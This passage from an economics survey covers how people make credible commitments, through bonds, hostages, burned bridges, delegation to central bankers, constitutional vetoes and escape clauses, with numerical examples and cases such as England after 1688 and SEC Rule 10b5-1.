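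The method has changed at least one accepted answer. Skreta showed in 2006 that a seller with two chances to sell a durable item to one buyer could do no better than post a price each time. In her analysis, the seller saw whatever the buyer reported. Doval and Skreta find that the seller can do better by combining posted prices with rationing, so that a buyer who asks for the item sometimes doesn't get it. This probably helps because a failed sale is then weaker evidence that the buyer's value is low, which gives the seller less reason to cut her price.

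All this relies on a mechanism that keeps the report from the designer. Doval and Skreta assume that the designer follows the current period's rules, and Vartiainen assumes that the website doesn't leak the winning bid. Akbarpour and Li's auctioneer would break the rules or leak the bid if doing so were profitable and nobody could tell. Vartiainen argues that an intermediary has less to gain from a high price than the seller does, and usually has a reputation to protect. But a seller who runs her own website can read every bid on it, so she is in the same position as the dealer in Connecticut.

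## Penalties, removed options and delegated decisions

An auctioneer can make her rules more credible by publishing the bids or by keeping herself from seeing them. Other people who make public commitments need blunter measures, such as setting a penalty, removing an option or leaving a decision to someone else. They usually set these up when they expect fairly small temptations to break the commitment, so the measures may not hold if their interests change more than anyone expected.

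### Bonds and hostages

A *bond* is money that the announcer deposits and forfeits if it breaks the pledge. Like any penalty, the bond has to be at least as large as the most the announcer could gain by breaking the pledge. A small firm that might one day gain 500 that way may not have 500 to deposit.

Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure their agreements, and economists still use the word *hostage* for anything an announcer would lose by breaking its word. Schelling's kidnapped prisoner can guarantee his silence in this way. He can confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has never committed one, commit one in front of the kidnapper.

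Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives the example of an employer who pays for training and worries that the employee will then leave. The employee can sign a contract to repay part of the cost if he leaves, or he can buy a house near the job. Either will keep him there if he would lose more by leaving than he would gain from another offer. Only the contract compensates the employer if the employee leaves anyway, but the employer may learn more from the house purchase. Moving weakens the bargaining position of anyone who expects a better offer, so an employee who moves willingly probably doesn't expect one.

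Raub also shows that people may refuse to post a valuable hostage if they could lose it through bad luck. Suppose a job is worth 10 to an employee, and there is a one-in-five chance that he will fall ill, have to leave and lose the hostage. He will refuse to post anything worth more than 50. If he might gain 60 by taking an outside offer, no hostage is both large enough to keep him from leaving and small enough for him to accept. *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2010) discusses bonds that compensate people for the possibility of forfeiture. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 would need 5 in compensation.

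Schelling's bargainers mostly bound themselves to gain an advantage over an opponent. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, thought economists had neglected commitments that help two parties do business, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) includes a model of them. In a version with invented numbers, a buyer orders a part from a supplier. The cheapest way to make it requires special equipment that costs 12 and has no other use. Once the supplier has the equipment, making the part costs another 20. The supplier has to buy the equipment before anyone knows how much the part will be worth to the buyer, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

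If the buyer can cancel without paying, the supplier has to charge 40. The buyer then takes the part only when it is worth more than 40, which is 60 per cent of the time, and the supplier's margin of 20 on those sales just covers the equipment. The buyer gains 18 on average. If the buyer instead posts a hostage of 12, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the supplier recovers the 12 it spent on equipment whatever happens and can lower the price to 32. Since cancelling costs the buyer 12, it takes the part whenever the part is worth more than the 20 it costs to make. The buyer's average gain rises to 20, although it will sometimes pay 32 for a part worth only 25.

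Someone has to want to collect the hostage, but they shouldn't gain more from a cancellation than from a sale. In this example, the supplier makes 12 whether the buyer takes the part or cancels. If the hostage were worth 20 and the price were still 32, the supplier would make 8 more from a cancellation and might try to provoke one, perhaps by withholding information or doing the job as badly as the contract allows. It could also spend less than 12 on equipment, claim to have spent the full amount, and find a pretext for keeping the hostage. Williamson suggests that a hostage with no value to its holder can avoid these problems. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the ugly one. But such a hostage doesn't pay for the supplier's equipment if the buyer cancels.

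Demanding a hostage often looks like bullying. A chain may insist on owning the land under its franchised restaurants and renting it to the operators on short leases, so that any operator it expels loses what he spent on the building. Williamson argues that the operators might choose such terms themselves. When many customers are passing through, an operator who serves bad food keeps all the savings, while the damage to the chain's name mostly hurts the other operators. If the operators owned the chain jointly, they would want some way to punish anyone who did this.

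### Paying to be released

Suppose the supplier has promised a customer its entire output for March and posted a bond of 50, which the customer will receive if the parts don't arrive. Another firm then offers to buy the same parts. The supplier would gain 40 by selling to that firm, and the customer would lose 15 by going without. Because the bond is larger than the gain, the supplier won't simply break its promise, but it can pay the customer to release it. Any payment between 15 and 40 leaves both better off than if the promise were kept. If they share the gain of 25 equally, the supplier pays 27.5 and gets its bond back, and the parts go to the other firm.

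| Bond | What the supplier does | Supplier's gain | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | breaks the promise | 40 | −15 |
| 10 | breaks the promise and forfeits 10 | 30 | −5 |
| 20 | breaks the promise and forfeits 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 50 | pays 27.5 to be released | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The customer doesn't receive the parts in any of these cases. The bond only affects how much the supplier pays for not delivering them, and the customer can bargain over that amount once the bond exceeds 40. With a bond of 50, the customer ends up better off than if the parts had arrived, so it has no reason to complain. If nobody could waive the bond, the supplier would deliver the parts and each would be 12.5 worse off.

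A release becomes a problem when the people who agree to it aren't the ones who relied on the pledge. A third party that holds the bond may waive it for a modest sum, as in Schelling's house sale. The customer then loses 15 and has no say. The customer's own customers, who aren't party to the contract, also have no say and may lose if they planned around the March delivery.

A price rise leaves less room for such a deal, because existing customers lose whatever the supplier gains by charging them more, and they may lose some of their own sales too. If they do, their loss exceeds the supplier's gain and no payment would suit both sides, so a bond of 50 does prevent a breach that would gain the supplier 40. A bond that the audience holds therefore prevents breaches in which the audience would lose more than the announcer would gain, and lets the announcer pay to commit the rest. Thousands of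 customers would also find it hard to agree on a release, though they might find it just as hard to organise to collect the bond.

### A charge for every point of inflation

A fixed penalty stops deterring a breach altogether once the temptation exceeds it, while a penalty that grows with the size of the breach loses its effect more gradually. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (Walsh, 1995) describes a contract of this second kind between a government and its central bank, under which the bank's rewards or penalties depend only on actual inflation.

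In the inflation game, the policymaker chooses inflation of *b*/*a*, where an extra point does as much harm, *a*π, as it brings benefit, *b*. Suppose the government charges the bank *c* for each point of inflation. The bank now compares *a*π + *c* with *b*, and chooses

π = (*b* − *c*)/*a*.

If *c* equals *b*, the bank chooses zero whatever the public expects, so the public can believe a promise of zero. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, a charge of 4 per point removes the whole temptation. The contract doesn't specify how the bank should set policy. Walsh considers this its main advantage, because the bank remains free to respond to economic shocks.

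If *b* doubles to 8 and the charge stays at 4, the bank chooses inflation of 4 per cent, the old *b*/*a*, because the charge now offsets only half of *b*. This is still better than the earlier fixed penalty of 10, under which doubling *b* led to inflation of 8 per cent. To restore zero inflation, the government would have to double the charge just when surprise inflation had become twice as valuable to it.

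Even with the original *b*, the government has little reason to collect the charge, since it also benefits from the surprise inflation. Walsh describes a rule that can avoid this problem, under which the government fires the central banker if inflation exceeds a set level. The government may be glad of the inflation once it has happened, but it also wants low inflation in future. If it can easily find a replacement, it loses nothing by firing the banker.

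The simple contract also works only if the bank weighs unemployment against inflation as society does. A bank that cared only about inflation would need a more complicated contract. A charge large enough to matter to a central banker may also be hard to implement.

New Zealand adopted something similar in a law that took effect in February 1990. The finance minister and the governor of the central bank agree on and publish an inflation target, which was 0 to 2 per cent in the early agreements. The governor then decides how to meet the target and can lose his job if he misses it. The government can get the target changed, but not in secret. Walsh thought the design matched the theory well but that its effectiveness was still untested in 1995.

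### Burning the bridge

An announcer who faces a penalty can still break the pledge, but one who removes the option cannot, as in Schelling's example of the burned bridge. Suppose an army holds an island that is worth 10 to either side, and a bridge connects it to the mainland. If the enemy lands and the army fights, each side gets −5. If the army withdraws, it gets 0 and the enemy gets 10. The commander can announce that he will fight, but while the bridge stands he would rather withdraw, so the enemy lands. If he burns the bridge, he can only fight. The enemy would then get −5 by landing, so it stays away and the army keeps the island.

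The enemy has to know about the fire. If it thinks the bridge has gone with probability *p*, its expected payoff from landing is 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 10 − 15*p*. It will land unless *p* is at least two-thirds. A commander who burns the bridge without convincing the enemy gets −5, when he could have withdrawn and got 0. He also has to act before the enemy is committed. If its boats have already sailed and can't turn back, the fire only guarantees a battle. The same happens if both sides cut off their own retreat at the same moment, each hoping the other will give way.

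Once the bridge is gone, the commander cannot withdraw, however much they want to. This makes a removed option stronger than any bond, but also more dangerous. If the enemy has ten times the expected force and lands anyway, the army is destroyed. Similarly, a supplier that has sold ten years' output in advance at a fixed price may go bankrupt if copper becomes expensive enough, in which case its customers lose both the fixed price and the parts.

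Few options disappear for good. Engineers can rebuild a bridge, and a firm can buy back a factory it has sold. The cost of restoring the option acts as a penalty, and the announcer will pay it if the gain from breaking the commitment is large enough.

A firm can also weaken its alternatives by investing in something it can't resell. The investment binds the firm only through its effect on later choices, because the money is gone whatever the firm does next. Suppose the supplier pledges to keep making a part that earns it 10 a year, but could earn 15 by using the factory for something else, so its temptation to stop is 5. If it installs machinery that is useless for any other product but cuts the cost of this one by 8 a year, the part earns 18 and the temptation falls to −3. If the alternative later becomes worth 30, the temptation rises to 12, and the supplier drops the part and scraps the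 machinery. Williamson notes that buyers can reassure suppliers in the same way. A buyer with specialised equipment will keep ordering in worse conditions, so a supplier can offer it a lower price even if the buyer posts no bond.

The audience can also own the assets that the announcer could use against it. In Williamson's model, the buyer can own the special equipment, such as the dies for stamping a part, and lend it to whichever supplier bids lowest. If the supplier then demands more money, the buyer takes the dies elsewhere. With the numbers used above, the buyer pays 12 for the dies and 20 for each part, and gains 20 on average, as much as with the best hostage. This works only if the equipment is easy to move, and a supplier may not take good care of equipment it doesn't own.

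Removing one option can also make others more attractive. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (Rogoff, 1986) gives the example of a government that can no longer raise money through inflation and turns to tariffs. If lawmakers overlook this effect, their law may leave society worse off. Similarly, a supplier that can't raise its price may lower its quality.

### Choosing someone who wants something else

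The announcer can also leave the decision to someone whose interests differ from its own. In 1985, Rogoff proposed that governments delegate monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the public's *a* is 1 and the banker's is 3, the banker chooses a third of the inflation that the government would. Her own preferences lead her to choose less inflation, so nobody has to penalise her for inflating.

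With *b* fixed at 4, the best choice would be a fanatic who cared only about inflation. But the benefit of surprise inflation varies, and a fanatic won't respond when it is large. Rogoff mentions a country that needs to shed some of its debts to prepare for war. Suppose *b* is 4 in nine years out of ten and 16 in the other, and the public doesn't know in advance which it will be.

| Banker's dislike of inflation (the public's is 1) | Inflation in ordinary years | Inflation in the emergency year | Average cost to the public |
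|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 5.3% | −2.1 |
| unlimited | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A negative cost means that the public does better than it would with zero inflation every year, because it gains so much from the surprise in the emergency. The best banker here dislikes inflation about three times as much as the public does. If the emergencies were milder, the best banker would be closer to the fanatic.

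Rogoff expected the legislature to complain that such a banker allowed too little inflation and then reappoint her so that people would expect low inflation the next year.

The delegation can go wrong if the banker's preferences aren't what they seemed. Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain of them. Rogoff replied that the public only needs to know that some groups of candidates are more likely than others to dislike inflation, which it can judge from their careers, friends and past statements. Such evidence helps in choosing a banker but offers little protection if she changes her mind in office.

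A government also shouldn't let the banker choose her own objectives. By Rogoff's reasoning, a banker who dislikes inflation would prefer to hand policy to someone who dislikes it even more. Walsh shows that the banker would therefore choose to be judged by a measure that ignores unemployment, however much the public cares about it. He thinks this may help explain why central bankers so often ask for a mandate limited to inflation.

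### Taking the power back

A government that can appoint a central banker can usually also dismiss her or change the law, so people who don't trust it to keep inflation low may also doubt that it will leave the central bank alone. McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a contract between the government and the bank only relocates the problem. Rogoff had already considered a version of this objection, in which the central bank is a "mere veil" and the government overrules it as soon as the two seriously disagree.

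He replied that overruling a central bank takes time. In the United States, for example, a major change in the law involves committee hearings and debate. Suppose workers agree on wages a year at a time, and the government needs 18 months to take control of monetary policy. Its plan is public from the start, so by the time it controls the bank, workers have negotiated new wages and expect 4 per cent inflation. The government delivers 4 per cent, surprises nobody and suffers a loss of 8. It would have lost nothing by leaving the bank alone, so it has no reason to take the power back, even though it can.

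The delay works because it lasts longer than the wage agreements. It does much less for someone who has bought a ten-year fixed-rate bond. She sees the change coming but is locked in for the remaining eight and a half years, unless she can sell to someone who doesn't know about it. Audiences should therefore compare the time the announcer needs to change the arrangement with the time they need to get out.

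Delay also depends on legislators who are willing to stall. Rogoff pointed out that nobody would bother to do so if everyone in the legislature wanted to overrule the central bank. The process is slow only because some members represent creditors or others who would lose from inflation.

Several later papers look for procedures that make revocation slow or difficult. Walsh argues that governments find it harder to change institutions than policies, because changing a law may require a special majority or at least a public announcement. *Inflation Targeting*, a study of New Zealand and Canada, similarly argues that changes to objectives fixed by law are visible. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* recommends that politicians appoint a board of trustees for long terms and that the trustees choose the policymakers, so that a new government has to wait to influence the bank. Giordani and Spagnolo,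 in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply directly to McCallum that political institutions can slow down a renegotiation, reduce what the government gains from it or prevent it altogether. The European Central Bank is a strong example because its independence rests on a treaty between many governments.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, was more sceptical. He found that delegation adds nothing to a government's credibility if the government can replace the central banker at no cost. If replacing her is costly, delegation improves poor outcomes but makes the best policy harder to sustain. One likely reason is that a government with a reputation keeps inflation low because it fears the consequences of losing the public's trust, and delegation gives it less to fear. On Jensen's account, only prohibitive costs would make the best policy credible. Rotondi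 (2000), also titled *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, disputes that the costs must be that high.

Some commitments survive certain shocks but not others, which places them between pledges that can be dropped without penalty and pledges that cannot be dropped at all. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, model a government that can adopt a zero-inflation rule and later abandon it, with a separate loss for each step. Every year, the government sees the size of the shock to the economy before it decides whether to be bound by the rule. The rule forbids any response to the shock, which is a drawback when the shock is large.

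In the basic case, each move costs 1 and shocks have a standard deviation of 1. Solving the model with those values shows that the government adopts the rule only when the shock is smaller than about 0.9 in either direction. Once it has the rule, it keeps it unless the shock exceeds about 2.6, which happens in fewer than one year in a hundred. For shocks between 0.9 and 2.6, the government continues as before, with or without the rule. If the cost of leaving doubles, the upper limit rises to about 3.1.

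McCallum is right that delegation can't create a commitment out of nothing, but it can still be useful. A government that would break a promise of low inflation for a gain of 8 may still leave a central bank alone if ending the bank's independence would bring a loss of 20. If the government's interests change so much that breaking the promise would bring a gain of 50, the bank's independence won't last.

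### Parliament and Crown after 1688

Governments can also bind themselves by giving more people a veto. *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* argues that an independent central bank is a more effective commitment in countries where several political players can block a change. It adds that independence doesn't solve the problems that arise when citizens are poorly informed.

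The best-known historical case is England after the revolution of 1688. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Stuart kings had trouble borrowing because they could change the terms afterwards. Charles II, for instance, suspended payments on much of his debt in 1672. After the revolution, the Crown depended on Parliament for its taxes, and it later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Many of the government's lenders had influence in Parliament, so the Crown could no longer default without the consent of people who would lose money.

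The amount people were willing to lend supports this account. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, although the country was at war for most of that time. North and Weingast also pointed to the fall in interest rates on long-term government loans, from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

Critics have concentrated on the interest rates. Gregory Clark looked at returns on land and other private assets and found no sign that property had become more secure after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about four decades, partly because of wars, and that they moved with Dutch rates. So the new constitution can't have convinced lenders overnight. By the 1730s, lenders had also seen the government repay its debts for a generation, and its reputation for repayment may explain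 the low rates just as well as Parliament's veto does.

David Stasavage accepted that Parliament mattered but argued that it protected lenders only when their allies controlled it. Many lenders supported the Whigs, and the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs were in power than when their Tory rivals were. The reliability of a veto therefore depends on the interests of the people who hold it. A lender who bought a long-term bond from a Whig government in 1708 had to deal with a Tory government two years later.

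A constitutional amendment would be harder to reverse than an ordinary law, but its drafters would have to write it before they knew what emergencies would arise. Rogoff noted, for example, that economists understood oil shocks far better in 1986 than in 1960. Governments may abuse a vaguely worded exception for emergencies, but if the amendment lists every case, only the government will find it worthwhile to check whether it is complying.

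Someone also has to enforce the constitution. Rogoff found it plausible that a constitution ultimately rests on reputation, because people expect that abandoning it would lead to something uncertain and probably bad. A government may then keep an unwelcome monetary rule because breaking it would put many other promises in doubt, a penalty much larger than the value of the rule alone. But this penalty applies only if people see the promises as a package, and a government that wants to break one will try to present it as a special case.

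Announcers often combine these devices, as New Zealand did when it delegated monetary policy to a governor and made him liable to dismissal. The table lists them separately because they fail for different reasons.

| Device | What it changes | Who must enforce it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond or hostage | what the announcer loses by breaking the pledge | a holder who can collect and wants to, often with a court's help | a larger temptation, a paid release, or a holder who provokes the breach |
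| Charge that grows with the breach | what each further step away from the pledge costs | whoever imposes the charge | a temptation that grows while the charge doesn't, or a collector who shares in the gains |
| Burned bridge | which actions are possible | nobody, while the option is gone | an audience that doesn't know or has already moved, or a rebuilt bridge |
| Specialised investment | how well the announcer's alternatives compare with keeping the pledge | nobody | a much better alternative |
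| Transfer of assets | who controls what the announcer could use against the audience | the new owner, with a court's help | assets that can't move, or a way to get them back |
| Delegation | whose preferences decide | the agent, and a government that doesn't overrule her | an agent whose preferences change, or a government that takes the power back |
| Constitutional limit or veto | how many people must agree to break the pledge | those who hold the veto | veto holders who come to share the temptation, or other ways to the same end |
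| Delay before revocation | when a change can take effect | people who will use the procedure to stall | an audience that needs longer than the delay to get out, or a legislature in which nobody objects |

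## Escape clauses and conditional commitments

Vetoes, delays and bonds all make a pledge harder to get out of, which is useful until something makes the pledge ruinous to keep. Suppose that in 90 years out of 100 the supplier has no reason to raise its price. In another nine years it would gain 40 by raising it, and in the remaining year, when copper is scarce everywhere, it would gain 500.

A penalty of 600 keeps the price steady in all hundred years. The supplier then gives up 40 in each of the nine bad years and 500 in the worst one, or 8.6 a year on average. If the customers' extra business is worth 6 a year, the supplier does better to promise nothing. Suppose it instead promises to pay customers an *exit fee* of 100 if it raises the price. In the nine bad years it would rather give up 40 than pay 100, so it holds the price. In the worst year it raises the price and pays the fee.

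| Cost of raising the price | Years in a hundred in which the price holds | Average yearly cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 100 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 600 | 100 | 8.6 |

With the fee, the supplier is 1.4 a year ahead if customers value a pledge of 99 steady years in 100 about as much as a pledge of 100. They may well do so, because a loss of 500 might bankrupt the supplier and so end the stricter pledge too.

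An exit fee is one kind of *escape clause*, a term set in advance that lets the announcer depart from a pledge at a stated price or under stated conditions. The fee enters the arithmetic like any other penalty, but customers know from the start that the supplier may leave and what they will receive if it does, so they can plan for it. Nobody has to investigate how bad the year is either, because a supplier that pays 100 to raise its price shows that the rise is worth at least that much to it.

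Any fee between 40 and 500 would work. A fee of 41 would be risky because an ordinary bad year might be slightly worse than expected. Raising the fee by 100 costs the supplier only 1 a year.

The timing of the supplier's exits matters as well as their frequency. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2000), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that abandons its plans with a constant probability known to the public. A supplier that left its pledge at random one year in a hundred would give its customers the same odds that the pledge is kept as the exit fee does, but it would still have to hold the price in nearly every disastrous year, at an average cost of about 8.5.

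### Who decides that the year is bad enough

The supplier could instead pledge to hold its price "unless costs rise exceptionally". If the supplier itself decides which rises are exceptional, it gains 40 by calling each of the nine bad years exceptional. The price then holds in only 90 years, as it would with no penalty, so customers who understand this will treat the pledge as a bare promise.

If the clause is tied to the published price of copper, the supplier no longer judges when it applies. But the supplier would then get no relief if its factory burned down, and it could raise its price in a year when copper doubled even if it had bought its copper before the increase.

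An arbitrator can consider such details, but may get them wrong. Suppose he accepts a quarter of the false claims that the supplier makes in ordinary bad years and rejects a tenth of its justified ones. A false claim is worth 10 on average, so a non-refundable filing fee of 15 deters it. In the disastrous year, the supplier pays the 15 and has a one-in-ten chance of bearing the 500 anyway, which comes to 65 on average. That is cheaper than the exit fee of 100, though riskier for the supplier. (Raising the price without permission must still cost more than 500.)

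In *I'll Tell You Tomorrow*, Choi (2022) analyses an employer that wants to promote a worker only if business turns out well, and that has to judge for itself whether it has. The worker would rather leave now than stay and miss the promotion. Before the outcome is known, the employer gets a private hint of it. Ideally, it would let the worker go if the hint was bad enough. But if it never has to promote anyone in a bad year, it loses nothing by keeping him, so it will claim that the outlook is good whatever the hint.

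Choi's remedy makes that claim risky for the employer. If it asks the worker to stay, it must promote him with some probability even if business turns out badly. Suppose a promotion gains the employer 1 in a good year and loses it 1 in a bad year. For the employer to release the worker whenever the chance of a good year is below 20 per cent, the probability of promotion in a bad year must be 25 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, the employer expects to gain 0.2 from a good year and lose 0.8 × 0.25, also 0.2, from a bad one.

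Real escape clauses are often vague. Under the Swedish Electricity Act, a network company can ask the regulator to change its revenue cap if circumstances warrant a substantial increase or if "other valid reasons apply". Tangerås and Gick (2023), in *Contracting with endogenously incomplete commitment*, model a regulator who can offer only a few standard contracts to companies whose costs vary widely. An escape clause gives high-cost companies terms that suit them better, but the regulator then has to pay lower-cost companies more under the standard contracts to stop them from using the clause.

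Tangerås and Gick find that such a clause can still be worth including, and that a vague one is nearly optimal when no particular level of cost is very likely. This doesn't justify the supplier's vague clause, because the supplier would both declare the emergency and set the new price. The Swedish company can ask for new terms, but the regulator writes them.

### Overruling a central banker at a cost

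*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) showed that a government's power to overrule its central banker can serve as an escape clause, although it also weakens her promise of low inflation. In the model, the government appoints an inflation-averse banker, as Rogoff proposed, but can overrule her if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance. The banker follows her own preferences while economic shocks are small. When a shock is so large that the government would otherwise accept the penalty and overrule her, she changes policy just enough to prevent it.

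Take the same numbers as for Rogoff's banker, with *b* at 4 in ordinary years and 16 in the one year in ten that brings an emergency, and suppose that this banker wants zero inflation whatever happens. If the banker delivers inflation of π, the government would gain (*b* − π)²/2 by overruling her. When the cost of overruling her is *K*, she can keep inflation at zero if *b*²/2 is no more than *K*. Otherwise she has to allow

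π = *b* − √(2*K*).

| Cost of overruling the banker | Inflation in ordinary years | Inflation in the emergency year | Average cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2% | 14% | −1.4 |
| 13.5 | 0% | 10.8% | −5.8 |
| 32 | 0% | 8% | −5.4 |
| 128 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The government would gain 8 by overruling her in an ordinary year and 128 in the emergency. A penalty of 13.5 for overruling her therefore keeps inflation at zero in ordinary years and makes her respond to the emergency. The result is much better for the public than the average of −2.1 under Rogoff's best banker, who also allowed some inflation in ordinary years. The government never incurs the penalty, because the banker gives way before it overrules her.

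The weakness is that the cost doesn't depend on the government's reasons. If a government facing election defeat would gain 128 for itself from a short boom, the banker also has to give way.

### When a simple limit works best

Sometimes nobody can verify that an exception is needed, and no fee can be used to test the claim. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked what rule people should set for themselves if they expect both genuine needs to spend and temptation. Under a fairly mild condition, the best rule is to save at least a fixed amount and otherwise choose freely.

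Suppose a woman has 100 to divide between this year and later. If she spends *c* this year, her satisfaction is θ log *c* + log(100 − *c*), where θ measures how much she needs money this year. θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and only she will know it. When she chooses *c*, she will give the future only 0.8 of the weight she now thinks it deserves.

| Her need this year (θ) | Spending she would choose today for that need | Spending if she is free to choose later | Spending if she must save at least 44.4 |
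|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.00 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| 1.50 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

The limit binds whenever θ is above 1. The average need in those cases is 1.25, for which she would want to spend exactly 55.6, so raising or lowering the limit wouldn't improve it. She will still overspend a little when her need is low. Banning some amounts in the middle of the range would make her spend more in some cases and less in others, and would leave her worse off on balance.

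This rule is strictest when her need is greatest, the opposite of what one might expect from an escape clause, because she would be tempted to claim a great need whether or not she had one. The condition is that larger needs don't become rare too quickly. With a weight of 0.8, their frequency can fall by up to about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in need, over the range in which the limit doesn't bind.

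The supplier's temptations don't fit this pattern, because they jump from 40 to 500 with nothing in between. A separate, expensive escape clause for the rare case can do better than a simple limit.

Athey and colleagues (2005) reached a similar result for monetary policy. In their model, as Choi describes it, the best constraint on a central bank with private information is a fixed upper bound on its policy. Below that bound, the bank can respond freely to what it knows, and nobody has to check its reasons.

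### Announcements that bind only a little

There are reasons besides rare disasters to avoid binding oneself too tightly. In *The Strength of Weak Commitments*, Li and Xiong describe a manufacturer that announces its retail price before its supplier has set the price of a component. The manufacturer can change the retail price later, at a cost.

Suppose a manufacturer buys a component from a supplier and can sell 100 − *p* units of its product at a retail price of *p*. Without an announcement, the supplier charges 50 for the component and the manufacturer charges 75 for the product. The manufacturer earns 625 and the supplier earns 1,250. Now suppose the manufacturer announces a price of 50 and would lose about 156 by changing it. If the supplier charges 25 or less, the manufacturer keeps its word and sells 50 units. If the supplier charges more, the manufacturer would rather take the loss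 of 156 and raise its price, so the supplier would lose sales. The supplier earns 1,250 whether it charges 25 or goes back to 50. Li and Xiong assume that it then chooses 25, which doubles the manufacturer's profit to 1,250 and benefits consumers.

If the manufacturer couldn't change its announced price at all, the supplier could charge more for the component than the product sold for. The manufacturer's threat to abandon its announced price keeps the supplier's price down. In this example, the manufacturer gains from announcing a price only if changing it would cost no more than about 1,111.

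Li and Xiong also show that when demand is volatile enough compared with this cost, the manufacturer will sometimes change its price whatever the supplier does. They mention Lucid Motors, which announced a price of $52,500 for an electric car in 2017 and later launched it at $87,400.

An announcer can also bind itself partly by ruling out some actions and leaving the rest open. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, give the example of a fishing company that sends out a certain number of boats. Its competitors can see the most it can catch, but not how much it will catch. If the possible commitments divide the company's choices into separate, unbroken ranges, it does no worse than with no commitment and no better than with a complete one. If the ranges overlap or have gaps, it may do worse than with no commitment, because there can be several equilibria after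 it chooses a range, and competitors may expect one that hurts it.

### What certainty is worth to the audience

An escape clause saves the announcer money when conditions are bad, but people may wait to see whether the announcer uses it before they rely on the pledge. In *Providing Certainty*, Choi, Schlom and Zhu study a government that offers a subsidy to encourage early investment.

In a numerical version of the example, a firm can invest 10 now or next year, and gets a benefit of 2 in each year after investing. Each unit of subsidy is equally likely to cost the government 1 or 2, and everyone will learn which next year. If the government could refuse to subsidise anyone who waited, it would promise a subsidy of 12 if the unit cost turned out to be 1, and nothing if it turned out to be 2. The firm would expect a subsidy of 6, just enough for it to invest now, and the government would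 expect to pay 6.

But if late investors also qualify, the firm will wait. It can invest next year if the subsidy is 12 and stay out if it is zero, for an average gain of 2. To prevent this, the government has to promise 8 in the cheap case and 4 in the expensive one. The firm still expects a subsidy of 6, but the government now expects to pay 8. The firm doesn't value certainty for its own sake, and the government spends the extra 2 on it only so that the firm gains nothing by waiting.

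An announcer that can't decide yet can at least commit to a date for deciding. Choi cites the US Air Force, which used to tell pilots only at the end of their ten-year service requirement whether they would get rewards for staying. Many had decided to leave years earlier. In 2023 the Air Force announced that it would commit to a decision when a pilot had between one and three years left.

### Share sales that executives can cancel

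American executives who plan stock trades in advance have long had an escape clause that carries almost no penalty. Rule 10b5-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, gives them a defence against charges of insider trading if they planned a trade when they had no important private information. For example, an executive can arrange in January to sell 10,000 shares in July, and a broker will sell them even if she has learned something by then. But she can also cancel the plan without breaking the ban on insider trading, which covers only buying and selling.

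Suppose the shares trade at $50 in July, and she knows whether news in August will move them to $40 or $60, outcomes that were equally likely before she found out. If she always lets the plan run, she gets $50 a share and gains nothing from what she knows. If she cancels when the news is good, she either sells at $50 before a fall or keeps shares that rise to $60, an average of $55. The right to cancel is therefore worth $5 a share, or $50,000 on the whole plan. It turns her commitment to sell into an option to sell when she knows the price is too high. A cancellation fee of $10 a share would remove her gain.

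In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Alan Jagolinzer found that executives' sales under prearranged Rule 10b5-1 trading plans tended to come after good performance and before bad, and earned larger abnormal returns than the trades of colleagues who did not use plans. He also found evidence that executives tended to end sales plans early when performance was about to improve.

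The returns don't show how much executives gained by cancelling plans, because some executives seem to have adopted them already knowing that bad news was coming. Companies also didn't have to disclose the plans or their cancellation, so researchers could see only some of them. *Gaming the System* (Larcker et al., 2021) later found suspicious patterns in single-sale plans and in plans that allowed a sale soon after adoption, particularly before the next earnings announcement.

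The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. Directors and officers now have to wait at least 90 days, and sometimes up to 120, after adopting a plan before they can trade under it. When they adopt a plan, they must certify that they have no important private information. The amendments also restrict overlapping plans and single-trade plans, and require people to act in good faith both when they adopt a plan and while it is in effect. Changing the amount, price or timing of a trade counts as adopting a new plan, which restarts the waiting period. Companies must report each quarter which directors and officers have adopted or ended plans.

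These changes deal mostly with how plans begin. An executive can still cancel without paying a fee or proving a need, and cancelling still doesn't count as a trade. But shareholders will now learn about it, she has to wait before selling under a new plan, and a suspicious cancellation may weaken her defence for earlier sales. Even so, the executive in the example would still gain $10 a share by cancelling before good news if she didn't need the money soon. A rule that delayed every cancellation until after the next earnings announcement would remove most of that gain, because the planned sale would go ahead before the news came out.

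### Pledges that wait for enough others

A pledge can also depend on what other people do. In an *assurance contract*, people agree to contribute to a project only if enough others agree too. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, collecting money only if a campaign reaches its target.

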